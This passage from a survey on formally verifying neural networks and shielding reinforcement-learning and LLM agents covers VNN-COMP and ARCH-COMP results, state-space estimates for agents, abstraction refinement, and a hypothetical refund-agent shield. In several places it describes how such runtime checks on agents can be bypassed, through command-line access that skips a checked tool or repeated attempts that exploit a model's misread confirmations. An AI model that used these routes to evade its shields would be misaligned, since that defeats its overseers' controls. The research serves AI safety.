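*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a larger contest, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. VGGNet16 and the vision transformers moved up to the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions (94%). It solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 questions, up from 64.5%, and again solved all of the ACAS Xu questions. Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

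A new version of the format for stating properties can express conditions that compare several networks or several runs of one network. A property must still be a formula about numerical inputs and outputs.

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. The 2025 contest included 50 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claim to have proved one of them was wrong. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, claimed 12 proofs on these questions, and another entrant, CORA, claimed 18. Separately, the tool NNV declared 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases robust, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so their results must conflict in at least 19 cases.

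The methods in NeuralSAT and CORA are meant to be sound, so the fault there is most likely in the code. NNV also includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want every claimed proof to come with a certificate that a simpler program could check.

### When the network steers something

In all these contests the network runs once, whereas a controller runs repeatedly and each output affects its next input. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to the same 12 control systems as the year before. Each benchmark includes the equations of the physical system. A tool starts with a set of possible initial states, bounds the network's output over that set, uses the equations to work out which states the system could be in a moment later, and repeats. Each round slightly overestimates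 the set of possible states, and the next round starts from that enlarged set.

The controllers in the 12 systems are tiny, and none has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. The network in the cruise control benchmark has five layers of 20 neurons, which works out to roughly 1,800 parameters. It must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down, making 50 decisions in that time. All four tools took about three seconds or less to prove that it does, although one of them, immrax, analysed a variant in which the network reacts continuously.

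VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, shows what the loop adds. Nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, tell a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft begins about 130 feet above an intruder and is sinking towards it. Over ten steps it must never come within 100 feet vertically, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. Some tools cannot follow all those choices efficiently, so the organisers let them fix a rule for the pilot:

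| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always takes the middle acceleration | Pilot always takes the one leading closer to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The full rule fails for the three faster descents because one bad sequence of choices is enough to break it. The two proofs for the slowest descent do not establish the full rule. With up to three options each second, there can be as many as 59,049 sequences in ten seconds, and each proof covers only one way of choosing.

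No tool could verify two of the 12 systems in their original form. The first is a spacecraft whose speed limit depends on its distance from the docking target. Its controller has two layers of 256 neurons. Simulations looked fine, but the set of possible states that CORA computed grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of initial velocities in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, since the controller and the physics are comparatively simple.

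The second is a pole balanced on a cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and must hold the pole almost still from the eighth second to the tenth. CORA proved this after shrinking the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

Network size is not the main cause of either failure. Here too, training can matter more than size. On a robot navigation task with two controllers of identical architecture, CORA took 412 seconds for the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds for the one trained to be robust.

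### How far this is from a language model

Size is the most obvious difference. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. That is about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than 5 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. These ratios are poor estimates of difficulty because parameter counts are misleading. But at this scale, running today's tools for longer would not be enough, because bound propagation has to pass through every layer, and its overestimates tend to grow as it does.

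Architecture probably matters more than size. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. If two numbers are each known to within 10%, their product is known only to within about 20%, and a language model repeats such multiplications in every layer. A ReLU network avoids this problem because its weights are fixed. Language models also use the input-dependent normalization that the vision transformers leave out. And they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each token to the next input, so even a single reply requires running the network in a loop.

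The property to be verified is the hardest part to transfer from images to text. For a photo, "every image within 1/255 of this one" is a precise region, and people would agree that the label shouldn't change inside it. Text has no such natural neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is defined by permitted synonyms, five alternatives for each word of a 100-word prompt give 6¹⁰⁰ versions, more than 10⁷⁷. Defining it by small spelling changes doesn't preserve meaning, since changing "not" to "now" alters one letter but can reverse an instruction. There is also usually no single correct output to compare with.

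safeNLP is the competition benchmark closest to language, and it avoids most of these problems. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier that the tools verify takes only those numbers as input. Each region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a set of generated variants of a sentence, all with the same meaning.

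α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions, but the answers concern the small classifier alone. A proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box, and a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger model, which is a sensible role for a network with 4,000 parameters.

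Direct verification of language models is at an early stage. The safeNLP designers cite nine earlier papers on verifying language-processing networks, the oldest from 2019, and found no agreed benchmark among them. In 2026 Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, proposed *ZonoGPT*, which aims to provide an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain represents sets of possible values, like the intervals above but usually more tightly. Neither year's VNN-COMP includes a model that generates text. Researchers have used model checkers on language models that choose actions in small environments, but this method queries the model for its choices and proves nothing about its weights.

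### One robust answer and a long task

Even without all these obstacles, a proof that a language model's next action stays the same under any small change to a given prompt would cover very little of what an agent does.

A robustness proof covers many inputs, but they are all nearly alike. If each of the 3,072 values in a small image can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single proof about a vision transformer covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images (a 1,466-digit number), all of which look the same to a person. After its first tool call, an agent reads a file or web page that nobody had in mind when choosing which inputs to cover, and the proof no longer applies. A task with 200 steps and 500 tokens per step would run the network 100,000 times, each time on a different input.

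A model can also be robust and consistently wrong. For example, a model that would forward a confidential report to an outsider however the request was worded passes the robustness test.

Even a proof that every individual answer is acceptable would not show that a sequence of answers is acceptable. An agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to email a summary to a contractor, but not to do one after the other. ARCH-COMP's tools can reason about sequences because each benchmark supplies a model of what happens between one decision and the next. An LLM agent's surroundings come with no such model.

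## How does an LLM agent's state space compare?

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, checking the order against email and bank records, and entering everything in an old reimbursement portal. Partway through, a new email changes the task. One detail the agent needs appears only in an earlier report, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

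On the lava grid, the state was just the agent's square. The state of this agent has three parts:

- The context is the text that the language model reads before its next action, including its instructions, the conversation, its own earlier actions and the results of its tool calls.
- The computers and accounts within the agent's reach include files, running programs, the inbox, the bank account and the portal's database.
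- The people and other agents it deals with also belong to the state, because what they know and want affects what happens next.

The model can read the whole context, but it can observe the computers only through its tools. Someone may have edited a file since the model last read it. The model has access to the portal's pages but not the database behind them, and it can observe people only through their messages. If the clerk who approves claims rejects any without an itemised receipt, that habit is part of the state, but no tool call will reveal it. Carr and colleagues' shield handled hidden information by tracking every state that fitted the agent's observations, but here there would be vastly more states to track.

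The agent can also lose information. When a conversation gets too long, the software around the model summarises or drops older messages, which is called compaction, so an instruction from the start of a long session may be gone by the end. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of the coding agent GitHub Copilot from one week in June 2026. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of the sessions and dropped over 70% of the prompt.

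### Upper bounds on the number of states

Language models read text as tokens. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the context holds K of them, there are T^K full-length strings. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context of one million tokens for all four of its latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. With a round figure of 100,000 for the vocabulary, the number of possible contexts is

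(10⁵)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000.

Shorter strings add only about one part in 100,000 to this count. Doubling the vocabulary would raise the exponent to about 5.3 million. The count excludes images, which these models also accept.

Storage adds far more states than context does. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, so it has 2^8,000,000,000 possible configurations, or about 10^2,400,000,000. Combining storage and context means multiplying the two counts, which adds their exponents, and the context's exponent of five million is too small to change the rounded total. An ordinary laptop has hundreds of gigabytes. There is no such bound for the people, since nobody has a list of the states a person can be in.

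Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) formally counted the context part of the state space in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. A Markov chain is like an MDP without choices, because each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. In their chain, every string that fits in the context is a state, and generating a token leads to the next state. Once the context is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. Their toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens and a context of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough to compute every transition probability.

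For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, they give a figure of about 10⁹⁶³², which is the number of possible transitions. Each full context has about 50,000 possible successors, one per token in GPT-3's vocabulary, so there are about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states.

This chain describes a model that only continues its own text. When an agent opens a web page, the page adds thousands of tokens to the context. The model does not determine the probabilities of these tokens, and the chain has no transition for adding them.

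### How long agents run in practice

Few sessions come near these limits. In the Copilot data, the median model call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an output of 247. The median session had 15 model calls and lasted 4.2 minutes. One session in ten had about 100 model calls or more and lasted about three hours or longer.

A smaller dataset covers two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, including themselves, between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens of earlier context.

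SWE-bench Verified has 500 real GitHub issues, such as bug reports, that an agent has to resolve by changing the code. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on it in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. The original OSWorld has short desktop tasks. *WeaveBench* (2026) has 114 tasks that require both a graphical interface and a command line.

| Setting | Typical tool calls | Upper end | What the agent can use |
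|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot sessions | median 13 | 111 at the 90th percentile | more than 45 tools |
| Claude Code and Codex sessions | median 25 | 176 at the 90th percentile, 1,438 at the 99th | more than 80 tools |
| SWE-bench Verified | means of 48 to 98 | limit of 300 steps | about 10 tools, including a command line |
| Original OSWorld | about 30 on average | fixed step limit | a desktop, by mouse and keyboard |
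| OSWorld 2.0 | 318 on average | tested with up to 500 steps | desktop applications and 31 websites |
| WeaveBench | median 76 | 471 | a screen and a command line |

The SWE-bench figures are for a context of 128,000 tokens with the full set of tools. The OSWorld 2.0 average comes from Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting.

The newer benchmarks therefore involve many more steps than a typical coding session. But the 7.8% of Copilot sessions with a compaction account for 39% of all tool calls, so a guarantee that covered only short sessions would miss much of the work. Both deployment datasets are limited to programming, and the Copilot sample comes only from the United States. Agents that handle email or accounts may behave quite differently.

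People also intervene while the agent works. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated user, runs averaged about seven user messages. In one of the longest runs, the user sent 27 messages and made 332 tool calls to inspect the work, and the agent took over 1,000 steps.

The number of tools varies less than the number of steps. *TRACER* (2026), a paper about choosing which tools to show an agent, describes six sets of benchmark tasks with 21 to 128 tools each and an average of 2.6 to 40 tool calls per task.

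### The five senses of scale side by side

In this table, the grid world column describes the grids in the shielding papers, and the control column describes the examples from ARCH-COMP. The entries marked "derived" are calculations from the figures above.

| | Grid worlds | Pac-Man | Control benchmarks | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 25 to about 18,000 | about 10⁵⁰ for one level | infinitely many, each described by a few numbers | up to about 10^2,400,000,000 with one gigabyte of storage (derived) |
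| Horizon | unlimited | unlimited | 10 to 500 decisions | usually tens of tool calls, sometimes over 1,000 |
| Actions | mostly 4 or 5 moves | a handful of moves | an advisory or a few numbers | any text; about 10¹²³⁵ strings of 247 tokens (derived) |
| Model of the environment | comes with the grid | comes with the game, though the probabilities may need estimating | equations supplied | missing for most of what the agent can reach |
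| Rule | avoid certain squares | never meet the ghost | keep a distance or stay within a range | often depends on what a text means |

LLM agents are least unusual in their horizon. The pole-balancing controller makes 500 decisions, more than most coding agents make in a session.

However, long tasks leave very little room for error at each step. Suppose a company will accept a 1% risk of a serious violation over a task with 318 tool calls. If the risks add up, each call can contribute about 0.003% on average. Showing a rate that low by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 95,000 independent calls without a failure. A proof would avoid such a test, but it would need what the fourth and fifth rows of the table describe.

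### Why the state count misleads

Control benchmarks have the most states of the four in the first row, infinitely many, yet the tools at ARCH-COMP proved the cruise control system safe within seconds. The number of states is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, for several reasons.

Most of the states in the LLM agent's column never occur. Nearly all of the 10^5,000,000 possible contexts are gibberish. Liu and colleagues' sample contains 761 million model calls, so its agents passed through at most 761 million contexts. Even a trillion calls a day for a thousand years would produce fewer than 10¹⁸ contexts.

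This helps with testing more than with proof. A sound method has to cover every context that could occur, including text written by an attacker, and nobody can list those contexts in advance. Even if leaving out the gibberish left an average of only two plausible tokens at each position, a million positions would still allow 2^1,000,000 contexts, or about 10^301,000.

A huge state space can still be easy to check if it is regular enough. Suppose an agent has a thousand files and three tools, which read a file, write to a file and email a file to an outsider. Each file is marked public or private, and no tool can change the mark. The email tool sends only public files. The rule to check is that no private file ever goes to an outsider. The state records each file's mark and whether the agent has sent it, which gives 4¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁶⁰², even without the files' contents.

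A program that listed these states one at a time would never finish, but symbolic methods can check them without listing them. The formula "file 17 is private and the agent has sent it" covers a quarter of all the states, and the checker only has to show that the agent cannot reach any of them. The other files don't affect this, so the checker needs to consider only the four combinations of whether file 17 is private and whether the agent has sent it. The same argument works for every other file.

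Induction proves that the rule always holds, whether there are ten files or infinitely many. At the start the agent has sent nothing, so the rule holds. If the rule holds now, it also holds after the next action, because the email tool sends only public files and the other two tools send nothing.

Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest shield benefited from a similar regularity, since nearly all of the console's memory was irrelevant to the oxygen rule.

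### Missing transition rules

The induction argument works because it accounts for everything the agent can do. If the agent also gets a command line, the proof fails, even if the number of files stays the same. Commands can change a file's mark, upload a file without using the email tool, or run a script the agent has just downloaded. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the effects of every command the agent might run, or restrict what the commands can do.

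Part of an LLM agent's transition rule is available. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the probability of each possible next token in any context, which is how Zekri and colleagues filled in the table for their toy model. The missing part is the environment's response, such as the output of a command, the text of a web page or the clerk's reply. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that shielding requires the behavior of the safety-relevant part of the environment to be known, and that the environments of LLM agents structurally violate this assumption.

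That claim is too broad to cover all LLM agents. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds acts on a database whose rules a programmer wrote, and someone could turn those rules into a formal model. The claim is much more convincing for agents with a browser or a command line, which make up most of the agents in the deployment data.

Estimating the missing probabilities would require seeing the same state many times, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* did with its simulator. An LLM agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, because its context normally grows with every step while it works on a request. Benchmarks can get around this by resetting the environment. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each OSWorld task starts from a saved snapshot of a virtual machine. Researchers can restore the snapshot and try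 the same action again, which isn't possible with a bank transfer or an email to a real person.

A designer might instead assume the worst about everything unknown, as Pranger and Könighofer did with their patrolling adversary. That worked because the adversary could only move around a grid. If the model allows any command to have any effect, every command might break the rule, so the shield will block all of them.

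### Free-form actions

A shield for the lava grid stores four risk values per square. An LLM agent's action is a piece of text, and there are about 10¹²³⁵ possible texts of the median Copilot output length. A preemptive shield, which gives the agent a list of safe actions, is therefore impractical unless the designer restricts the format. A post-posed shield only has to judge the one action the agent proposes, but it has to predict what that action will do. That may be easy for a command that deletes a named file. For a command that runs a new script, the shield would have to analyse the script, and no algorithm can correctly predict the behaviour of every program.

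Counting tools hides this problem. Fan and colleagues removed their agents' separate tools for files, searches and web pages, leaving only a command line and two bookkeeping tools. The largest model then resolved 69.4% of the SWE-bench issues, up from 65.8%, at about half the cost. With far fewer tools, it could still do almost anything. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the three most used tools account for more than 80% of all calls, and in both products one of those three runs commands.

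Tools with narrow inputs are much easier to check. A refund tool might accept only an order number and an amount, and a program can compare the amount with what the customer paid. An agent that also has command-line access to the same database can bypass this check.

### A changing environment

Even an accurate model can go out of date during a task. *OSWorld 2.0* delivers emails and chat messages while the agent is working, and in some tasks the screen changes after the agent looks at it but before it clicks. The agents tested there repeatedly missed information that arrived partway through a task. The benchmark's designers scripted these changes, so a model of the benchmark could include them. But in an office, a colleague may change a folder's permissions or a supplier may redesign its website without anyone updating the model.

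The agent can also change during a session. In about 6.4% of the Copilot sessions, a different language model replaced the first between two user requests, because the user chose it or the service switched automatically. A guarantee that relied on the first model's behaviour would no longer apply, but a shield's proof would still hold, as it does after retraining.

An LLM agent also decides what to do next based on what it finds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, points out that nobody can verify a plan made this way before the agent has generated it. A runtime monitor can still check each action as it comes, but not later actions that the agent has yet to generate.

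## How far does abstraction shrink the problem?

In the example with a thousand files, a checker had to consider only four combinations per file, because the other files made no difference to the rule. An abstraction is a smaller model that applies this idea deliberately, merging states and keeping only the details relevant to the specification. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests leaving out the temperature and the drone's destination. Abstraction can shrink the problem enormously, but a proof about the small model is useful only if its conclusion also holds for the large one.

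### When a proof carries over

Suppose each of the twelve dry squares on the lava grid holds a coin, and there are no adversaries. The agent's square and the remaining coins then make 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 states. If two states differ only in which coins are left, they offer the same moves, and each move has the same chance of ending on each square. Merging all such states leaves the original sixteen, and every risk figure for them is exactly right for the grid with coins.

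This relation between states is a bisimulation, defined for MDPs in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008). Merged states must have the same labels, such as "lava" or "not lava". For every choice in one state, the other must also have a choice that leads to each group of merged states with the same probability.

Simulation is a weaker relation. A small model simulates a large one if it can match every step of the large one, though it may also take steps that the large one cannot. If the small model never breaks a safety rule, the large one never does either, because the small model includes everything the large one can do. A violation in the small model may be a false alarm caused by one of the extra steps.

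That argument covers rules that must hold whatever the agent does. To build a shield, a designer must instead determine whether the agent has a safe move, and the extra steps can make it look as if one exists when it doesn't. If the designer merges a2 with c2, the merged state appears to have safe moves because a2 has some, but an agent on c2 has none. A shield for merged states should therefore allow a move only if it is safe from every state in the group, which makes the shield more cautious. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, warn that imprecise abstractions can restrict an agent so much that it never finds its best policy.

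### Refining after a false alarm

A false alarm also shows where the small model is too coarse. Suppose an agent on the lava grid follows a fixed plan. It goes south from row 4, east along row 3, north from d3 to the exit, and north from rows 1 and 2. From the start it walks through a3, b3, c3 and d3 to the exit and never touches ice.

A checker could begin with only two merged states, lava and everything else. In that model the agent can step from "everything else" into lava in one move, because the plan can lead there from c2 (by a slide) and from d1. This is a false alarm on the full grid, where the agent's first step from the start leads to a3. The checker can then split c2 and d1 into their own group and check again.

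| Round | Merged states | How the agent seems to reach lava | Squares to split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | directly | c2, d1 |
| 2 | 3 | through c2 or d1 | b2, c1 |
| 3 | 4 | through b2 or c1, then c2 or d1 | b1 |
| 4 | 5 | not at all | none |

The agent's group now has ten squares, and no step of the plan leads out of it. Five merged states are enough to prove the plan safe from the start.

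In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this procedure in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their program takes its first groups from the conditions in the code it checks. In one example, two variables x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the code only tests whether x < y, x = y or y = 2. The nine combinations of values fall into five groups, each made up of the combinations that give the same results on all three tests.

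Splitting groups in the best possible way is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The program therefore uses a fast method that may split a little more than necessary. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which allow up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Two existing model checkers could not handle the design. The new program merged values of 144 of the roughly 350 variables, refined the result three times and found a subtle error.

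*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), the journal version, notes that most abstraction at the time was done by hand and took considerable creativity.

Probabilities make refinement harder. A single run into lava disproves "never enter lava", but disproving "enter lava with a probability of at most 5%" requires evidence that combines many runs and the choices that lead to them. Chadha and Viswanathan show that three simpler forms of evidence, including plain sets of runs, cannot express every violation, so they use a small MDP as the counterexample instead. Finding the smallest such MDP is again intractable in general, but a fast algorithm finds one from which nothing more can be removed.

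### Pac-Man in pieces of a million states

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, chose their abstractions by hand. In their version of Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. A game ends when he has all the dots or a ghost catches him. Leaving out the dots cuts the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². That was still too many to check at once, so they made two further reductions:

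- They looked only ten steps ahead and ran a separate check for each situation, covering just the states within reach. Separate checks are legitimate because the δ-shield never removes the safest move, so shielding one state leaves the lowest risk in every other state unchanged.
- They calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results. Ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within ten steps dropped out.

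Many of these checks covered about 10⁶ states. The largest maze took 269,426 checks and about five and a half hours on one processor core, or 0.07 seconds per check. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites this study to claim that shields can handle environments with billions of states. That figure is the size of the whole environment, but the model checker worked on far smaller pieces.

The model of the ghosts' behaviour is also simplified. Jansen and colleagues estimated it by watching ghosts in smaller mazes, and recorded Pac-Man's position relative to the ghost only roughly, such as near or far and north or south.

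The results are averages over 300 training games, so they include games from before the agent had learned much.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
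| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

Every game ends in a win or a capture, so the capture rates follow from the win rates. On the smallest maze, the shield cut captures from 96% of games to 16%. On the largest, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in almost every game, with or without the shield.

The shield did help him survive longer there. Each dot adds 10 points, each step subtracts 1 and a capture subtracts 500. If every game ended in capture, his average score of 340 with the shield means he collected an average of at least 84 dots per game. The same calculation gives a minimum of 37 without the shield.

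### Fork-lifts in a warehouse

In the second experiment, a fork-lift truck must deliver packages to an exit without meeting other trucks in narrow corridors. Jansen and colleagues shielded only the truck's decisions at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

| Crossings shielded | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | −186 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 303 |
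| 8 | 0.71 | 420 |

Shielding more crossings made little further difference, so most of the danger a shield could remove was at a few crossings. But the designers had to know the warehouse well enough to pick them. Even with eight crossings shielded, 29% of runs ended in a collision.

### What the Pac-Man reductions leave out

The model without dots is nearly bisimilar to the full game, because dots don't block movement and the modelled ghosts don't react to them. The real game ends when Pac-Man eats the last dot, while the smaller model continues, but any error this causes overstates the danger. If special dots let Pac-Man eat the ghosts, as in the original arcade game, the model would have to keep those dots to give exact risks.

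The ten-step horizon is riskier because it can only understate the danger. Suppose Pac-Man stands at the mouth of a dead-end corridor eight squares long, with a ghost four steps behind that always follows him at the same speed. If he walks in, he reaches the end after eight steps and the ghost catches him after twelve. A ten-step check therefore rates entering the corridor as perfectly safe. Two steps later the check covers the capture, but if he turns back then, the ghost will reach the mouth at the same time as he does. Every move now carries a capture risk of 1, so the shield allows them all.

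Jansen and colleagues kept the horizon short because capture was often certain over an unlimited horizon, and because errors in the ghost model would have accumulated.

The most serious problem comes from treating ghosts separately. Jansen and colleagues argue that collisions with different ghosts are statistically independent, which would make the combined risk from two ghosts with risks p and q equal to p + q − pq. This can be right for a fixed route, but the shield uses the lowest risk for each ghost, and those risks may belong to different routes.

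Suppose one ghost is following Pac-Man into a corridor with no side exits, and another is about to enter from the far end. He could escape the first ghost alone by running out of the far end, and the second alone by turning back. The lowest risk from each ghost alone is therefore 0, so the formula gives a combined risk of 0, although the two together are certain to catch him.

A δ-shield can then do harm. Suppose that instead of entering the corridor, Pac-Man could take a side passage with a risk of 0.05 from each ghost, or 0.0975 in total. The shield compares this with the corridor's supposed risk of 0 and blocks the side passage for any positive δ, leaving only the corridor, which is fatal.

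Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor win rates with three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which was too short for the shield to keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. The corridor example suggests that a longer horizon alone would not have solved this. The shield also became more permissive whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress, which may have caused some of the losses, but the experiments do not separate these causes.

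Calculating the joint risk would avoid the corridor mistake, but it takes a lot of computation. In a maze with 250 open squares, Pac-Man and one ghost have 62,500 combinations of positions. With two ghosts there are about 15.6 million, and with four about 10¹².

### Computing only the states that come next

A shield computed in advance covers many situations that never arise. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the shield while the agent is running. They tested this online shielding on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples without colliding with the other snake.

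A snake has a choice only at crossings. As soon as it enters a corridor, the program works out every situation the snake could face at the next crossing, given what the other snake might do in the meantime. The program then calculates the risk of each exit over a fixed number of further steps. If the other snake makes a choice before the first snake reaches the crossing, the program can rule out the alternatives and update the risks.

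The computing time of this method grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly depends on the size of the whole state space. Lengthening the snakes from 10 units to 15 barely changed the computing time, although it greatly increased the number of possible positions. With horizons of up to 17 steps, all 200 measured calculations finished within a second. At 20 steps, the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average was over ten seconds and the slowest took minutes.

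With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one won 54. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an extended version of the study, adds an experiment in which the agent approaches its opponent to cut it off. An agent trained with a strict shield won 906 test games with the shield on but only 698 with it off. An agent trained without a shield won 870 without one. An online shield used in training therefore has to stay on afterward, and it still needs a model of the opponent's behavior.

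LLM agents would probably leave enough time for such calculations, since the median Copilot session has about one model call every 17 seconds. The obstacle is working out what could happen next. A snake at a crossing has only a few ways to go, but if an agent had just ten possible actions with ten possible results each, looking 17 steps ahead could involve 100¹⁷ = 10³⁴ sequences. Real commands and web pages have far more than ten possible results.

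### Shielding only where the network is unproved

Another way to save work is to switch the shield off where the agent doesn't need it. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine shielding with neural network verification. They trained more than 250 agents on Particle World, a simple navigation task with obstacles, and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each agent would behave unsafely.

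The method first divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses sampling to sort them into probably safe and unsafe. A verifier then checks the probably safe boxes and moves any with a counterexample to the unsafe group. The networks averaged about 60,000 unsafe boxes each. Searching that many at every step would be slow, so the method merges them into fewer, larger boxes. The larger boxes may include some safe inputs, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

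While the agent runs, the shield is active only inside the unsafe boxes, which was 29% to 45% of the time for the five agents. A shield that was always on made an episode 31 to 40 times slower, while the combined method made it 13 to 22 times slower. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent, but it was done only once.

In a second task, robot navigation without a map, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification to save time. The savings there reached 71%, but the guarantee was only probabilistic.

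Unlike an ordinary shield's guarantee, this one no longer holds after retraining, because the unshielded boxes were verified for only one set of weights and someone has to verify them again. Designers also still need to know how the environment behaves. Corsi and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify large language models at all.

### A refund agent with 32 states

A hypothetical LLM agent that handles one refund request at a time illustrates what abstraction could do. The agent chats with the customer, looks up the order and can use a tool to queue a payment. No money may go out unless the customer has logged in and confirmed the refund, and the order is refundable. Researchers have already enforced comparable rules on real tool calls.

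The agent's context alone can take about 10^5,000,000 forms, but the rule depends only on three yes-or-no facts and the phase of the request (talking, queued, paid or closed). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 states. The model assumes that a queued payment always goes out and that the three facts cannot change once the payment is queued.

The deletion procedure from the lava grid also works here. It first deletes the seven of the eight paid states that break the rule, then the seven matching queued states, which always lead to those paid states. It deletes nothing else, because the agent can always close the request while talking, so 18 states remain. The resulting shield lets the agent queue a payment only if all three facts are true. A programmer could write this as a single if-statement, and it works for any language model and for conversations of any length.

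The proof carries over only if the 32-state model simulates the real system, which means every real event must match a step in the model. Giving the agent a command line would break the proof, as it did with the thousand files, because the agent might send money without using the queue, and the model has no step from "talking" to "paid". The shop also has to ensure that the assumption about the queue holds, for example by locking the order while a payment is pending.

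The proof depends just as much on reading the three facts correctly. A program can look up whether the customer is logged in and decide whether an order is refundable if the policy is "within 30 days of purchase". Refundability is harder to determine if the policy is "arrived damaged", and confirmation is harder still when it comes as a chat message. A customer might write "Yes, but only if it goes back to my old card", and someone has to decide whether that counts as confirmation.

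If a language model makes this decision, the shield won't catch its mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly reports a confirmation in 1% of cases where the customer gave none. If the agent tries to pay in 10,000 such cases and the other two facts are true, the shield lets about 100 payments through. An attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of success within 69 independent attempts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same limitation for cameras. A shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

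The shop could replace the chat message with a button that records the confirmation in the database. The shield could then read that fact reliably, but the model would still not include what the customer had confirmed. If the customer agrees to a refund of €20 and the agent queues €200, the shield treats the request as confirmed and allows the payment. Adding a fact for whether the two amounts match would fix this and double the model to 64 states.

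Automatic refinement would not have found this mistake, because it starts from false alarms and the 32-state model raises none here. Clarke and colleagues' program could extract a 30-day limit from the shop's code, but no line of code defines what counts as a confirmation in a chat. Some researchers try to learn abstractions from data instead. For the refund agent, the data would have to show which messages were confirmations and for what amount, so someone would still have to notice that the amount matters.

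## Can a learned model replace a hand-written one?

Nobody has written a model of an office's email system, but the system produces logs every day. A learned model is estimated from data like these logs. Shields and model checkers can use it in the same way as a hand-written model, but their results are proofs about the learned model. How much they prove about the real system depends on how much the model can differ from that system.

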